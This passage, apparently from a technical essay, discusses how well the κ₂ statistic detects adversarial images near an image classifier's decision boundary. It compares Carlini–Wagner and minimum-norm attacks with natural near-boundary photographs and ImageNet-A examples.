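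κ₂ also doesn't measure how natural an image looks. When Yu and colleagues loosened the L∞ limit from 0.03 to 0.1, the share of Carlini–Wagner images that their detector caught fell from 98% to 57%, even though the looser limit often produced visible distortion. Zhao and colleagues' margins had a similar effect, since larger changes raised κ₂ towards the values of natural images. A person would probably find the more distorted images easier to spot, although none of these studies asked people to judge them.

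A low κ₂ can still be useful evidence that somebody has tampered with an image, particularly if the attacker wanted the smallest possible change. Minimum-norm attacks leave images almost exactly on the boundary, and an image that close to it is unlikely to have come straight from a camera. This evidence concerns the image's history, and it bears on realism mainly in the second sense, how likely the input is to occur in ordinary use.

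Some natural photographs also lie near the boundary, such as one of a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. These photographs have a low κ₂ too, and some of the natural images that Zhao and colleagues' detector rejected were probably of this kind. Many of the ImageNet-A photographs, which a classifier got wrong with high confidence, probably lie well inside the wrong class and have a high κ₂, so a detector that rejects high counts might reject them.
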